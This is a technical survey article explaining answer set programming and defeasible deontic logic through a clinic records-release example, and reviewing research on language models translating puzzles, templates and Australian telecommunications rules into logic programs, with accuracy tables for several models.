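# Translating natural-language rules into answer-set and defeasible logic programs with language models

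## Rules with exceptions and the logics that represent them

Non-monotonic logics are formal systems for reasoning with rules that have exceptions. In these logics a new fact can overturn an earlier conclusion, whereas in classical logic a conclusion that follows from the premises still follows when facts are added. People ordinarily apply laws, company policies and ethical rules in the non-monotonic way, treating a rule as binding until someone points to an exception. Researchers have mostly written such rules in two families of formal language, answer set programming (ASP) and defeasible logic. ASP is a rule language whose programs run on software called a solver. In defeasible logic, a conclusion holds unless some applicable opposing rule remains undefeated.

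Writing these programs by hand is slow. *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025) cites anecdotal evidence from large encoding projects that an experienced coder manages only four or five pages a day. Since 2023 researchers have used language models to translate rules from ordinary language into formal programs, a step also called autoformalization. What counts as a correct translation depends on how the target language treats exceptions, and answer-set and defeasible logic programs treat them differently.

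### Why a plain "if A then B" fails

For example, a clinic might have three rules about medical records. The clinic must not release a patient's record. It may release the record if the patient consents. It must release the record if a court orders it to, unless a court has suspended the order.

In classical logic, the obvious way to write the ban is "if x is a patient, then release of x's record is forbidden", and the obvious way to write the consent rule is "if x is a patient and x consents, then release of x's record is not forbidden". If Ann is a patient who consents, these conditionals imply that release of her record is both forbidden and not forbidden. A contradiction classically implies every statement, so the rules and Ann's consent would also imply that the clinic may publish everyone else's records.

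The usual repair is to move the exceptions into the condition of the ban: if x is a patient, and x has not consented, and no court order in force covers x, then release is forbidden. This removes the contradiction, but the clinic must now prove that Ann has not consented and that no court order in force covers her, and a patient's file rarely contains either proof. If the file shows only that Ann is a patient, the ban no longer follows. Someone must also rewrite the ban whenever a legislature adds an exception, such as one for epidemics.

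Classical logic has trouble with rules that have exceptions because it is monotonic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) defines monotony as the property that if a set of premises Σ supports a conclusion φ, then Σ together with any further premises Σ′ still supports φ. Non-monotonic logics drop this property. *Controlled Natural Languages and Default Reasoning* (Gao, 2019) illustrates the change with a stock example: typically, birds fly; penguins are birds; penguins do not fly; Tweety is a bird. A reader reasonably concludes that Tweety flies, then retracts the conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. The word "typically" implies a condition, roughly "in the absence of information to the contrary", that classical logic cannot express.

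Rules of conduct have the same hidden condition even when they don't include the word "typically". In *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019) chose ASP for a customer-service chatbot because they consider ethical rules to be default rules, which allow exceptions. Cabalar, Ciabattoni and van der Torre argue that when a permission is an exception to a prohibition, the prohibition must be a default, which a monotonic logic of obligation such as the standard system KD cannot represent.

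### The clinic's rules in answer set programming

An ASP program consists of rules with a head on the left and a body on the right. The sign `:-` reads "if", a comma reads "and", and a full stop ends the rule. A predicate is a named property or relation, such as `consent`, and an atom applies it to something, as in `consent(ann)`. A capital letter is a variable, so a rule about `X` is shorthand for one rule about each individual in the program. A rule with no body is a fact. Here is the clinic's policy, with two facts about Ann at the top:

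```
patient(ann).
court_order(ann).

forbidden(X)  :- patient(X), not permitted(X).
permitted(X)  :- patient(X), consent(X).
obligatory(X) :- patient(X), court_order(X), not suspended(X).
permitted(X)  :- obligatory(X).
```

The atoms `forbidden(ann)`, `permitted(ann)` and `obligatory(ann)` all concern the release of Ann's record. The word `not` is default negation, so `not p` is true when the program cannot derive `p`. Ishay and Lee (2026), in *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, read any such rule as an instruction to derive the head if one can derive the plain atoms in the body and cannot derive the atoms behind `not`. The ban therefore applies to every patient for whom the program finds no permission, and nobody has to prove that a permission is missing. The last rule has no counterpart in the clinic's text. A human reader assumes that whoever must do something may do it, but without the rule the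 program would derive both an obligation to release Ann's record and a ban on releasing it.

The output of an ASP program is an answer set, also called a stable model, which is a self-supporting set of conclusions. The test for self-support uses the Gelfond-Lifschitz reduct, which *Answer Set Programming* (Eiter, Ianni and Krennwallner, 2009) defines relative to a guessed set of atoms M. The reduct leaves out every rule whose body contains `not a` for some atom `a` in M, and drops the remaining `not` conditions from the other rules. The resulting program contains no negation, so it has a single smallest set of consequences, found by starting from the facts and applying the rules until nothing new appears. If that set equals M, M is an answer set.

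For Ann, guess M = {`patient(ann)`, `court_order(ann)`, `obligatory(ann)`, `permitted(ann)`}. The rule for `forbidden(ann)` contains `not permitted(ann)`, and `permitted(ann)` is in M, so that rule goes. The rule for `obligatory(ann)` contains `not suspended(ann)`, and `suspended(ann)` is not in M, so the rule stays and loses that condition. The reduct is:

```
patient(ann).
court_order(ann).
permitted(ann)  :- patient(ann), consent(ann).
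obligatory(ann) :- patient(ann), court_order(ann).
permitted(ann)  :- obligatory(ann).
```

The two facts trigger the rule for `obligatory(ann)`, and that atom triggers the last rule, which gives `permitted(ann)`. The consent rule does not fire because nothing in the program gives `consent(ann)`. The result is exactly M, so M is an answer set, and the clinic must release the record.

The set N = {`patient(ann)`, `court_order(ann)`, `forbidden(ann)`} is a wrong guess and fails the same test. Neither `permitted(ann)` nor `suspended(ann)` is in N, so the reduct keeps every rule and drops both `not` conditions. N contains neither `obligatory(ann)` nor `permitted(ann)`, but the reduct derives both, along with `forbidden(ann)`.

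If we add the fact `suspended(ann)`, every candidate set must contain it. The reduct then omits the rule for `obligatory(ann)`, no permission can be derived, and the only answer set contains `forbidden(ann)`. With the rules unchanged, adding one fact replaces two earlier conclusions, the obligation and the permission, with a prohibition.

A constraint is a rule with an empty head, and it eliminates every answer set in which its body is true. Suppose the program also records what the clinic did, with a predicate `released`, and contains the line

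```
:- released(X), forbidden(X).
```

If the clinic has released the record of a patient who did not consent and whom no court order covers, the program has no answer set. The constraint works like the one-line program `p :- not p.`, which Eiter and colleagues use to show how a program can lack answer sets. A candidate set without `p` fails because the rule derives `p`, and a candidate set with `p` fails because the reduct deletes the only rule that could support it. A constraint suits conditions that no acceptable outcome may violate. It is a poor way to record breaches, because a breach then removes every other conclusion about the case. An ordinary rule with a head such as `breach(X)` records the breach and keeps those conclusions.

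### Default and strong negation

Default negation lets a rule apply when information is missing. This is often what a policy's writers intend, but it is sometimes dangerous, as in an example from John McCarthy that Eiter and colleagues retell. An agent should cross a railway line if no train approaches. If the condition is written as `not train_approaches`, the agent crosses whenever it has not noticed a train, whereas `-train_approaches` lets it cross only if it has established that no train is coming.

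The minus sign is strong negation, so `-p` is true only when a fact or rule establishes that `p` is false. Gelfond and Lifschitz (1991), in *Classical Negation in Logic Programs and Disjunctive Databases*, added it to logic programming because the older language could not deal directly with incomplete information. `-p` behaves like a new atom that can never occur together with `p`, so a program that derives both has no answer set. An atom can therefore be true, false or unknown.

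Combining the two negations is a common way to write a default. Under the rule `flies(X) :- bird(X), not -flies(X).`, a bird flies unless the program can derive that it does not.

In the clinic's policy, the choice between default and strong negation matters most for suspended court orders. If the file shows a court order but doesn't mention a suspension, `not suspended(X)` requires the clinic to release the record. With `-suspended(X)`, the program cannot establish that the order is still in force, so it derives no obligation and the ban applies. The word "unless" does not specify who has to find out whether the order still stands, so the translator has to decide. When the file is incomplete, default negation could lead the clinic to release a record it should have kept, while strong negation could lead it to defy a valid court order. For consent, default negation is the cautious choice,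 since a missing consent form leaves the ban in place.

### Programs with several answer sets

The clinic's program has exactly one answer set for any collection of facts about patients, consents, orders and suspensions. Eiter and colleagues give the general condition: if no predicate depends on itself through a `not`, the program has a single answer set. When two predicates each depend on the absence of the other, there may be more. Suppose a careless drafter describes the clinic's options with two rules:

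```
release(X)  :- patient(X), not withhold(X).
withhold(X) :- patient(X), not release(X).
```

With the fact `patient(ann)`, the guess {`patient(ann)`, `release(ann)`} passes the test because its reduct omits the `withhold` rule and keeps the `release` rule without its `not`, and therefore derives exactly the atoms in the guess. By symmetry, {`patient(ann)`, `withhold(ann)`} also passes. The guess with both actions fails because its reduct contains neither rule, and the guess with neither action fails because its reduct derives both.

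Because the program has two answer sets, its conclusions can be defined in two ways. Skeptical (or cautious) conclusions hold in every answer set, and here `patient(ann)` is the only one. Credulous (or brave) conclusions hold in at least one, so `release(ann)` and `withhold(ann)` both qualify, although no answer set contains both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the choice depends on the purpose of the reasoning. Skeptical reasoning suits someone who wants conclusions that nobody can contest, while credulous reasoning suits someone who wants an overview of the defensible options in order to choose among them on other grounds. A clinic deciding whether it has a duty would naturally use skeptical reasoning, and a lawyer looking for any reading of the rules that allows release would use credulous reasoning.

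Real policies also produce several answer sets. Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026), in *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, encoded an airline's baggage fees in ASP and found two or three answer sets for 94 of 300 queries. When a passenger had several bags of different weights, the total fee depended on which bag counted as complimentary. The researchers added an instruction to prefer the cheapest assignment, which is sensible but is also a policy decision made by whoever writes the program.

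Skeptical reasoning in ASP has a further peculiarity, which can catch someone who enters the facts of a case. One would expect that adding a conclusion already drawn to the list of facts changes nothing. Eiter and colleagues show that it can, with this program:

```
b :- not c.
c :- not b.
a :- not a.
a :- b.
```

The third rule excludes any answer set in which nothing else supports `a`. Only `b` can support it, so the single answer set is {`a`, `b`}. Adding `a` as a fact stops the third rule from excluding anything, so {`a`, `c`} becomes a second answer set and `b` is no longer a skeptical conclusion. This can happen only in a program with a cycle through `not`. Restating a derived atom as a fact is harmless in a program like the clinic's, which has no such cycle.

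### The same rules in defeasible deontic logic

In the ASP version, the ban has to mention permission in its own body because the standard ASP format, which the solvers clingo and DLV2 use, has no preferences over rules, as Calegari notes in *Defeasible Systems in Legal Reasoning*. In a medical liability example with two contradictory rules, clingo returned no result until an extra `not` condition was added to the general rule for the doctor who used medical knowledge correctly. It then returned an answer set with no liability.

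Defeasible logic keeps the general rule and its exception apart and records in a separate list which of them wins. Defeasible deontic logic (DDL) extends it with three operators: [O] for obligation, [F] for prohibition and [P] for permission. [F] release amounts to [O] -release, an obligation not to release. A DDL theory has three parts: a set of facts, a set of rules with labels, and a superiority relation, written `>`, which is the list of pairs saying which of two conflicting rules prevails. The clinic's policy becomes:

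```
r1: patient(X)                 =>  [F] release(X)
r2: patient(X), consent(X)     =>  [P] release(X)
r3: patient(X), court_order(X) =>  [O] release(X)
r4: patient(X), suspended(X)   ~>  -release(X)

r2 > r1     r3 > r1     r4 > r3
```

The double arrow marks a defeasible rule, whose conclusion normally follows but can be overridden by a stronger rule. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026), which encodes laws for robots in DDL, contrasts defeasible rules with strict rules, whose conclusions always follow from their premises. The wavy arrow in r4 marks a defeater, which can block an opposing conclusion but cannot establish one of its own. A defeater suits a suspension, which cancels the duty to hand over the record but does not create a ban; the ban comes from r1. DDL in this form has no counterpart to `not`, and writing `-suspended(X)` among the premises of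 r3 would require a stated fact that no suspension exists, so the exception needs its own rule.

Actual legislation contains rules with exceptions. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) encodes a section of Australia's National Consumer Credit Protection Act as a general prohibition on credit activity and a rule that permits it for licence holders, with the permission superior to the prohibition. Horner and colleagues work with an Australian telecommunications code that forbids a supplier to close a complaint but permits it when, among other things, the consumer consents. In one of their experiments, a language model added the absence of every exception to the premises of the prohibition. They comment that `complaint(X)` alone would have been enough, since the permissive rules already handle the exceptions.

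A proof of a conclusion in DDL requires an applicable rule for that conclusion, meaning a rule whose premises all hold. Each rule for the opposite conclusion must also either have a premise that can be shown to fail or be defeated by a superior applicable rule for the original conclusion. Different rules can defeat different opposing rules, so no single rule has to be superior to all of them.

Suppose Ann is a patient and a court has ordered release. Rule r3 is applicable and supports [O] release. Rule r1 is also applicable and opposes it, but r3 is superior to r1. The defeater r4 would oppose it too, but is not applicable because no suspension is on file. The obligation therefore holds. If a suspension is added, [O] release can no longer be proved, because r4 becomes applicable and nothing is superior to it. The ban, [F] release, now holds. Rule r1 supports it, r2 is not applicable because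 there is no consent, and r3 is applicable but r4 defeats it.

On every combination of facts that the clinic is likely to meet, the two encodings agree:

| Facts besides patient(ann) | ASP answer set adds | DDL proves |
|---|---|---|
| none | forbidden | [F] release |
| consent | permitted | [P] release |
| court order | obligatory, permitted | [O] release |
| court order, suspended | forbidden | [F] release |
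| consent, court order | obligatory, permitted | [O] release, [P] release |
| consent, court order, suspended | permitted | [P] release |

The row for a court order alone does not show a difference in what "permitted" means. Governatori and colleagues distinguish strong permission, which comes from an explicit permissive rule, from weak permission, which is the failure to prove a prohibition. With a court order and no consent, DDL proves no strong permission to release because r2 does not apply, but release is weakly permitted because the ban is defeated. The ASP program, which has an extra rule deriving permission from obligation, does not distinguish the two.

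The difference is larger when a conflict is unresolved. Governatori and colleagues describe a park where one rule forbids vehicles to enter and another obliges them to enter in an emergency, with no priority between the two. DDL is a skeptical logic, so it proves neither the prohibition nor the obligation, and both entering and staying out are weakly permitted. It does not produce two alternative sets of conclusions for someone to inspect, so a missing priority is easy to overlook. Without the pair r4 > r3 in the clinic's theory, r3 and r4 block each other in the case of the suspended order, r3 also blocks r1, and the logic proves neither a duty to release the record nor a ban on releasing it. Releasing the record is then weakly permitted instead of prohibited, and no error message appears. Choosing the priorities is as much a legal question as a logical one, because there are grounds for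 preferring the more specific rule, the higher-ranking one or the later one.

DDL can also represent violations that an ASP constraint would rule out. An obligation is consistent with the fact that nobody fulfilled it, and the two together amount to a breach. Governatori and colleagues add an operator, ⊗, for what becomes due after a breach. In one of their examples, an invoice creates a duty to pay within seven days, failing that to pay with 5% interest, and failing that to pay with 10%. A customer who pays the 10% has still complied with the rule as a whole, but would have broken two rules if the three duties were written separately.

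The two formalisms also differ in computing time. Governatori and colleagues show that computing all the conclusions of their logic takes time linear in the size of the theory, whereas deciding whether a variable-free ASP program has any answer set is NP-complete, so known methods take exponential time in the worst case. An ASP solver can nevertheless run either encoding, because Governatori (2024), in *An ASP Implementation of Defeasible Deontic Logic*, wrote the proof procedure of DDL as an ASP program that takes DDL rules as input.

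### Division of labour between model and solver

Systems that combine these logics with language models divide the work into three parts, as in the pipeline of Nair and colleagues. A language model translates the policy into an ASP program once, and at the same time writes a schema listing the facts a case may contain. For each new case, a language model fills in the schema from the case description, a step known as fact extraction. It is given the schema but never the full text of the policy. The solver clingo then derives the answer from the program and the facts. At the clinic, a model would write the rules about consent and court orders when the policy came into force, and a model would later turn a letter from Ann's solicitor into `court_order(ann)`. The solver would then work out whether the clinic must release the record. Because the solver always produces the same answer sets from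 the same program and facts, a wrong answer must come from the translation or the extracted facts, both of which a person can read and correct.

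## How a language model writes the program

To write the clinic's ban as a rule, a translator needs a vocabulary of names for the individuals and values involved, and predicates such as `patient` and `consent` to apply to them. Early language models could not reliably choose the vocabulary and write the rules in one step. Ishay, Yang and Lee (2023) found in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Generate Answer Set Programs* that GPT-3 wrote correct programs only with carefully designed prompts, so they split the job into stages, each with its own prompt.

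### Constants, predicates and rules in separate prompts

Ishay and colleagues tested the method on logic puzzles. In one of them, three employees of a furniture shop have each made one item, and the solver has to work out the price and the wood of each item from clues such as "Bonita's piece costs $325". Each prompt consists of an instruction, one or two solved examples and the new material. The stages run in this order:

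1. From the text of the puzzle, the model lists the constants, which are the names and values that the program will mention, grouped by category. For the furniture shop these are three employees, three prices and three woods.
2. From the text and the constants, the model writes the smallest number of predicates that relate the categories. Here one is enough, `match(E,P,W)`, which links an employee, a price and a wood. The solved examples explain each variable in an English comment, and the model writes a similar comment before its own predicate.
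3. From the constants and predicates alone, the model writes rules that generate every possible assignment. The researchers left the puzzle's text out of this prompt because the details would only be noise.
4. From the text, constants and predicates together, the model turns each clue into a rule that removes the assignments it excludes.

The solved example for the furniture puzzle includes the following lines, where a percent sign opens a comment:

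```
% the constants
employee("Bonita"; "Yvette"; "Tabitha").
price(225; 275; 325).
wood_type("ash"; "poplar"; "sandalwood").

% give every employee one price and one wood
{match(E,P,W): price(P), wood_type(W)}=1 :- employee(E).

% Bonita's piece costs $325
P=325 :- match(E,P,W), E="Bonita".

% the poplar item costs more than Yvette's
P1>P2 :- match(E1,P1,W1), match(E2,P2,W2),
         W1="poplar", E2="Yvette".
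```

The semicolons combine several facts into one line. The line with braces is a choice rule, which lets the solver pick any one combination of price and wood for each employee. The last two rules have a comparison as their head and work like constraints, eliminating any answer set in which the body is true and the comparison is false.

The order matters because each stage sets names that later stages reuse. The last prompt tells the model to use only the constants and predicates already provided, so the model should not add a second predicate for price when it translates a clue about prices.

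Two optional steps address weaknesses the researchers noticed in GPT-3. It sometimes applied arithmetic to text such as "9 inches", so an extra prompt converts constants into whole numbers where possible. It also struggled with clues of the form "of A and B, one is C and the other is D", which need at least three rules. Another prompt rewrites each of these clues as three simpler sentences: A and B are different, A is C or D, and B is C or D.

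On 100 test puzzles the method solved 81% with GPT-3 and 92% with GPT-4, compared with 71% for an earlier system trained specifically on such puzzles. The dataset supplied the constants, so the test did not measure how well the models extract them. Ishay and colleagues counted the mistakes at each remaining stage:

| Stage | GPT-3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting the constants | 3 | 1 |
| Paraphrasing clues | 2 | 4 |
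| Writing constraints: syntax | 3 | 0 |
| Writing constraints: meaning | 13 | 3 |

A typical syntax error was a wrong variable name. A typical semantic error was a reversed equation. For example, given a clue that one building is 15 square feet smaller than another, GPT-3 wrote a rule making it 15 square feet larger. When paraphrasing, GPT-3 also added clues that did not follow from the original. Most of the failed programs contained only one mistake, which a person could easily correct.

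The method needed more help outside this set of puzzles. For Sudoku, GPT-3 numbered the rows and columns from 1 but used a formula for the 3×3 boxes that works only if numbering starts at 0. For the Jobs Puzzle, in which four people hold eight jobs, the researchers first added unstated facts by hand, such as which jobs require higher education. GPT-3 then got one rule wrong, requiring any two holders of the same job to be different people when they should be the same person. The faulty rule has the same form as the rule in the prompt's solved example that no option may appear twice, so GPT-3 may have copied the pattern without adjusting its meaning.

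Ishay and colleagues suggest that a person could save time by checking only the programs that do not have exactly one answer set. This works for puzzles because they have a single solution, and a wrong rule often leaves none or several. It would not work for a policy like the clinic's. If a translator wrote `not consent(X)` where the policy requires consent, the program would still have exactly one answer set for every patient, but the answer would be wrong. The puzzles also barely test the non-monotonic part of ASP. The programs for the furniture shop, Sudoku and the Jobs Puzzle never use `not`, because their clues have no exceptions.

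### One prompt for the whole program

Later models can write the whole program in one response. Ishay and Lee use a single prompt with an optional guide to ASP, the text of the problem and instructions, but no solved examples or hand-written knowledge about the subject. They instruct the model to divide the program into named modules, to avoid atoms with many arguments, which can slow the solver down, and to have the program display intermediate atoms as well as the final answer so that someone can check it. If the model needs to revise its program, the next prompt adds the current version and the solver's output.

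For a puzzle about six houses and 25 clues, the model wrote separate modules for the constants, the choice rules, the constraints (one per clue) and the display. The modules followed nearly the same order that the staged prompts had imposed. The model also copied each clue into a comment above the matching constraint, which would help a lawyer compare a translated regulation with its source clause by clause.

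The first version of the program placed every occupation in exactly one house but did not limit each house to one occupation, although the puzzle states this at the start. As a result, the first answer set made the person in house 1 both a lawyer and an architect. The model added the missing rules after receiving this output. Missing rules are a particular danger in ASP because a program that lacks one usually still runs.

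### Training a small model on ASP

Another approach is to train a model on examples of ASP. In *LLASP*, Coppolillo, Calimeri and colleagues (2024) trained Gemma 2B, a small open model with two billion parameters, on about 3.7 million pairs of English instructions and ASP programs. They generated the pairs from templates for nine basic tasks, including assigning labels, forbidding a combination, joining two tables and stating a preference. A program filled the gaps for predicates and values in each template with random words from a list. Many of the instructions make no practical sense, such as labelling cities "red", "tree" and "sky", but the researchers accepted this because they wanted the model to learn the pattern of the code.

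One template asks for everything that has one property but lacks another. The instruction might be to select all vehicles except those recorded as Kawasaki motorcycles, and the correct program is

```
select(X) :- vehicle(X), not moto(X,"kawasaki").
```

This is the only one of the nine tasks that uses default negation, and its shape is that of a rule with one exception.

Coppolillo and colleagues scored each program for syntactic and semantic correctness. A program is syntactically correct if the solver clingo can read it. It is semantically correct if, on the same set of facts, it has the same answer sets as an expert-written program, known as the gold standard. Two programs can match on one set of facts and differ on another, so the semantic score could miss some errors. The researchers judged the untrained models' outputs by hand because those models may write different but equivalent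 code.

The first comparison used one instruction per task and five attempts at each. Coppolillo, Calimeri and colleagues, in *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Answer Set Programming*, a later journal version of the study, extended it to newer models. A selection of the average scores follows:

| Model | Syntactic | Semantic |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, before training | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
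| Copilot | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Mistral 141B | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| LLASP (Gemma 2B, after training) | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Qwen 2.5 Instruct (journal version) | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (journal version) | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4o (journal version) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the 2024 comparison, the trained model was the only one whose programs had the right meaning whenever they ran. ChatGPT 3.5, Copilot and Mistral 141B always wrote valid code, but about a fifth to a third of it did something else. All three failed every attempt at the Kawasaki task. Mistral 141B also failed every attempt at a task that asked for one label per city, with a program like this one:

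```
% give each city one label
1 { assigned(X, L) : label(L) } 1 :- city(X).

% no two cities may share a label
:- assigned(X1, L), assigned(X2, L), X1 != X2.
```

The instruction did not ask for the second rule. The program looks plausible with three labels and three cities, but it has no answer set with four cities. A policy translator that added such a restriction would make the policy stricter than its text, and no error message would appear unless a case violated the invented rule.

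Nine instructions are a small test, so the researchers also ran LLASP on 9,000 instructions containing words that had not appeared in training. It scored 0.97 for syntax and 0.89 for meaning. Its weakest task was label assignment, where it scored 0.73 for meaning.

LLASP at first depended heavily on the templates' wording. The 2024 study added ten rephrasings of one instruction to the training data, with poor results. For the journal version, Coppolillo and colleagues had Copilot write 21 variants of each instruction and trained on 20 of them. The retrained model scored 0.99 for syntax and 0.92 for meaning on the remaining variant. Another version, trained on pairs of joined tasks, such as an assignment followed by a constraint, scored 1.00 and 0.99.

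These scores show that a small model can learn a fixed set of patterns, and the researchers recommend this approach for users who cannot afford large models. The scores are weaker evidence that such a model can translate policies, because a template states its predicates and values outright, and even the joined tasks need only a few lines. In a regulation, the translator has to find the predicates and notice which clauses limit others. In the journal version, two general models without special training, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also had higher semantic scores than LLASP on its own nine tasks.

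Researchers have since moved to larger problems. *A Solver-in-the-Loop Framework for Improving LLMs on Answer Set Programming* (Schrader, Lange and colleagues) uses a solver to improve models on whole logic puzzles. *BLAST* (Borroto Santana, Coppolillo and colleagues, 2026) presents the first benchmark made specifically for ASP generation. It covers ten well-known problems about graphs, which are networks of points and links. The researchers tested eight language models on it and devised two measures of semantic correctness for ASP, addressing a need for better metrics identified in the LLASP studies.

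A graph problem is more demanding than a single template because the parts of its program have to use the same predicates and work together. The journal version of the LLASP study illustrates ASP with the task of finding the largest group of points that are all linked to one another. The program has a rule that puts each point inside or outside the group, a constraint that rejects any group with a missing link, and a preference for leaving out as few points as possible. Like the puzzles, however, these problems have strict conditions, so a high score on them would not show that a model can distinguish a general rule from its exception.

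### Why the target language matters

A model's accuracy also depends on the formal language it has to write. Beiser and Penz (2025), in *Making LLMs Reason?*, call the choice of that language the "intermediate language problem". They argue that the choice matters a great deal in practice because language models do not separate the form of a statement from its meaning. They add that it hardly matters in theory, because computer scientists can efficiently convert a problem from one formal language into another of sufficient power without changing its solutions.

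As evidence for the second part, Beiser and Penz cite experiments in which models reasoned better about familiar categories than about invented ones. Models more often accept "All cats are mammals, all mammals are animals, so all cats are animals" than an argument of the same logical form about "tumpuses", "wumpuses" and "vumpuses". Beiser and Penz conclude that a translation should use a language that suits the model and meaningful names. For "if it rains, the street is wet", they recommend something like `Rains → WetStreet` over `p1 → p2`, although a solver treats the two identically.

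Beiser and Penz compared translation into ASP with translation into Pyke, a Python rule engine whose if-then rules look like Python code. They tested eleven set-ups on short reasoning problems, many of them about invented creatures. Four set-ups translated into ASP and four into Pyke, with varying amounts of additional information in the prompt. The other three were baselines: direct answers, answers with step-by-step reasoning, and Logic-LM, an earlier system that also translates problems for Pyke. The largest difference in overall accuracy was 53.20 percentage points. That figure combines the effects of the language and the extra information, so it is not the difference between ASP and Pyke alone. Still, it shows that a poor result with one prompt and one target language is weak evidence of what a model could do with others. With GPT-4o-mini, a small and inexpensive model, Beiser and Penz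 improved on the previous best result by 50.50 points on one set of problems, ProofWriter, and by 21.20 points on another, ProntoQA.

For rules with exceptions, there is a further reason to care about the target. Ishay and Lee compared ASP with SMT, short for satisfiability modulo theories. SMT solvers extend classical logic with arithmetic and similar theories, and they are monotonic. Five models translated the same problems into each language, with no guide to either and with the chance to revise. The average accuracies were:

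| Benchmark | ASP | SMT |
|---|---|---|
| Logic-grid puzzles, hard | 75.2% | 84.0% |
| Logic-grid puzzles, up to 12 × 12 | 56.2% | 72.2% |
| Sudoku variants | 60.8% | 60.0% |
| Planning with disguised block-stacking problems | 53.2% | 60.6% |
| Default rules, skeptical questions | 92.9% | 35.8% |
| Default rules, credulous questions | 84.3% | 35.0% |
| Conflicting rules with stated preferences | 82.1% | 60.1% |

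SMT did better than ASP on most of the puzzles and planning problems. Ishay and Lee attribute this mainly to training data, since Python code for the SMT solver Z3 is far more common than ASP. On default rules, the SMT results were close to the 33.3% that guessing would give. The SMT versions answered "unknown" to 94.5% of the skeptical questions, though that was the right answer to only a third of them. SMT, like classical logic, cannot directly express default negation, which was also the difficulty with the clinic's ban.

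These results limit what we can conclude from Beiser and Penz's point about conversion. An expert can often build an SMT encoding that imitates default reasoning, but Ishay and Lee note that this takes sophisticated work for each domain. A language model translating a policy into SMT would have to do that work in addition to understanding the policy. In ASP, the model can write an "unless" condition almost as it appears in the policy.

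### A short guide to ASP in the prompt

Rodriguez Reiners, Tarzariol and colleagues (2026) attribute models' difficulties with ASP to the small amount of it in their training data and to the strict demands of its syntax and answer-set semantics. Without help, the models that Ishay and Lee tested kept misusing operators such as absolute value and made mistakes with pooling, the semicolon shorthand in facts like `price(225; 275; 325)`.

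Ishay and Lee therefore tried adding a long or a short reference guide to the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the long guide, a summary of clingo's manual, in 22,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The short guide, at 2,600 tokens, kept only the common constructions from the long one, such as basic rules, conventions for variables, operators, pooling and the usual forms of constraint. The accuracy figures below are averages for five models on the four puzzle and planning benchmarks. The error counts are for the four models trained to reason at length, tested on the set of logic-grid puzzles that runs up to 12 × 12.

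| Guide in the prompt | Average accuracy | Syntax errors | Missing constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 84 | 46 |
| Long (22,000 tokens) | 70.0% | 41 | 66 |
| Short (2,600 tokens) | 73.1% | 16 | 32 |

The long guide halved the syntax errors but increased the number of missing constraints by 43%. The guide contains no instruction to leave out clues, so Ishay and Lee attribute the increase to the length of the prompt, which came to nearly 30,000 tokens once it included the problem, the program and the solver's output. The short guide reduced both kinds of error. Both guides describe an advanced mode of clingo that extends a plan step by step, but the models used it more often with the short guide. On the planning problems, they never used this mode without a guide. With the long guide, o4-mini used it in 22% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in none; the short guide raised these figures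 to 76% and 94%.

The guides' effect varied across models and tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 48.8% with no guide to 79.3% with the short one. DeepSeek V3, the only one of the five models that does not reason at length before answering, rose only from 31.3% to 35.4%. On the Sudoku variants, neither guide changed the average much.

The guide did not clearly help with default reasoning either. Average accuracy with the short guide was 90.5% on the skeptical questions (92.9% without a guide), 81.0% on the credulous questions (84.3% without), and 82.4% on conflicting rules with stated preferences (82.1% without). This is probably because a default needs little more than an ordinary rule and the word `not`, which the models could already write, while the guide mostly prevented mistakes with operators and pooling. If so, a guide should be most useful for policies full of sums and lists, such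 as an airline's baggage fees. The rise in missing constraints could recur with any long policy, because the text of a regulation can easily take up more of the prompt than the 22,000-token guide did.

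## How accurately real regulations are translated

Regulations are a harder test than puzzles and templates because they contain nested lists, cross-references between clauses, and sentences that weren't written to be turned into logic programs. Horner and colleagues had language models translate the complaint-handling rules in Australia's Telecommunications Consumer Protections Code into DDL, then compared the output with a human analyst's gold-standard translation.

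### How the models received the text

The test covers clauses 8.2.1(a) to (c), which set out how a telecommunications supplier must handle customer complaints, including how soon it must acknowledge a complaint and when it may close it. The gold standard comes from an older project on the same clauses, which Dragoni, Villata and colleagues (2016) describe in *Combining NLP Approaches for Rule Extraction from Legal Documents*. They count 35 provisions in these clauses, nested up to five levels deep.

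An article of the code can run to four or five pages, so Horner and colleagues first had a language model, DeepSeek-R1, cut the text into short pieces called law snippets. The translating model tends to lose details when a snippet is too long and has less chance to reuse an atom when it is too short. As a compromise, the researchers split every list of more than two items and left shorter lists whole. The test clauses make up 22 snippets, and another 44 come from other parts of the code.

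In the basic set-up, a model receives one snippet at a time with a prompt that divides the work into four steps: define the atoms, work out the if-then structure, identify the obligations, permissions and prohibitions, and write the rules. The prompt also contains three solved examples. In one of them, the code requires suppliers to advise customers of the resolution of their complaint, and the model answer is

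```
complaint(X), resolution(X) => [O] informResolution(X)
```

The rest of the prompt gives instructions about form. Each rule may have only one conclusion. If the law contains "or", the model should write several rules. It should also break compound atoms into parts, writing `complaint(X), urgent(X)` instead of `urgentComplaint(X)`. The researchers added some of these instructions after seeing mistakes. For example, one model wrote a rule in which closing the complaint was both a premise and the conclusion, so the final prompt forbids any atom from appearing on both sides of a rule.

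Horner and colleagues tried this prompt on eight models and then varied the set-up in three ways:

- **All snippets in one prompt.** The models reused atoms slightly more often, but their translations became less detailed. They often merged facts into a single rule where the law needed several. OpenAI's o3 ignored the required division into snippets, so the researchers could not score it in this set-up.
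- **Fine-tuning**, which means training an existing model further on examples of the task. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on the 44 snippets from outside the test clauses, using three different training settings. With two of the settings, one pass through the examples improved the translations. Further passes made them worse, a sign that the model was fitting itself too closely to a small set of examples.
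- **Two stages.** One model extracted the atoms, each with a short description, and a second model wrote the rules from the text and the list of atoms.

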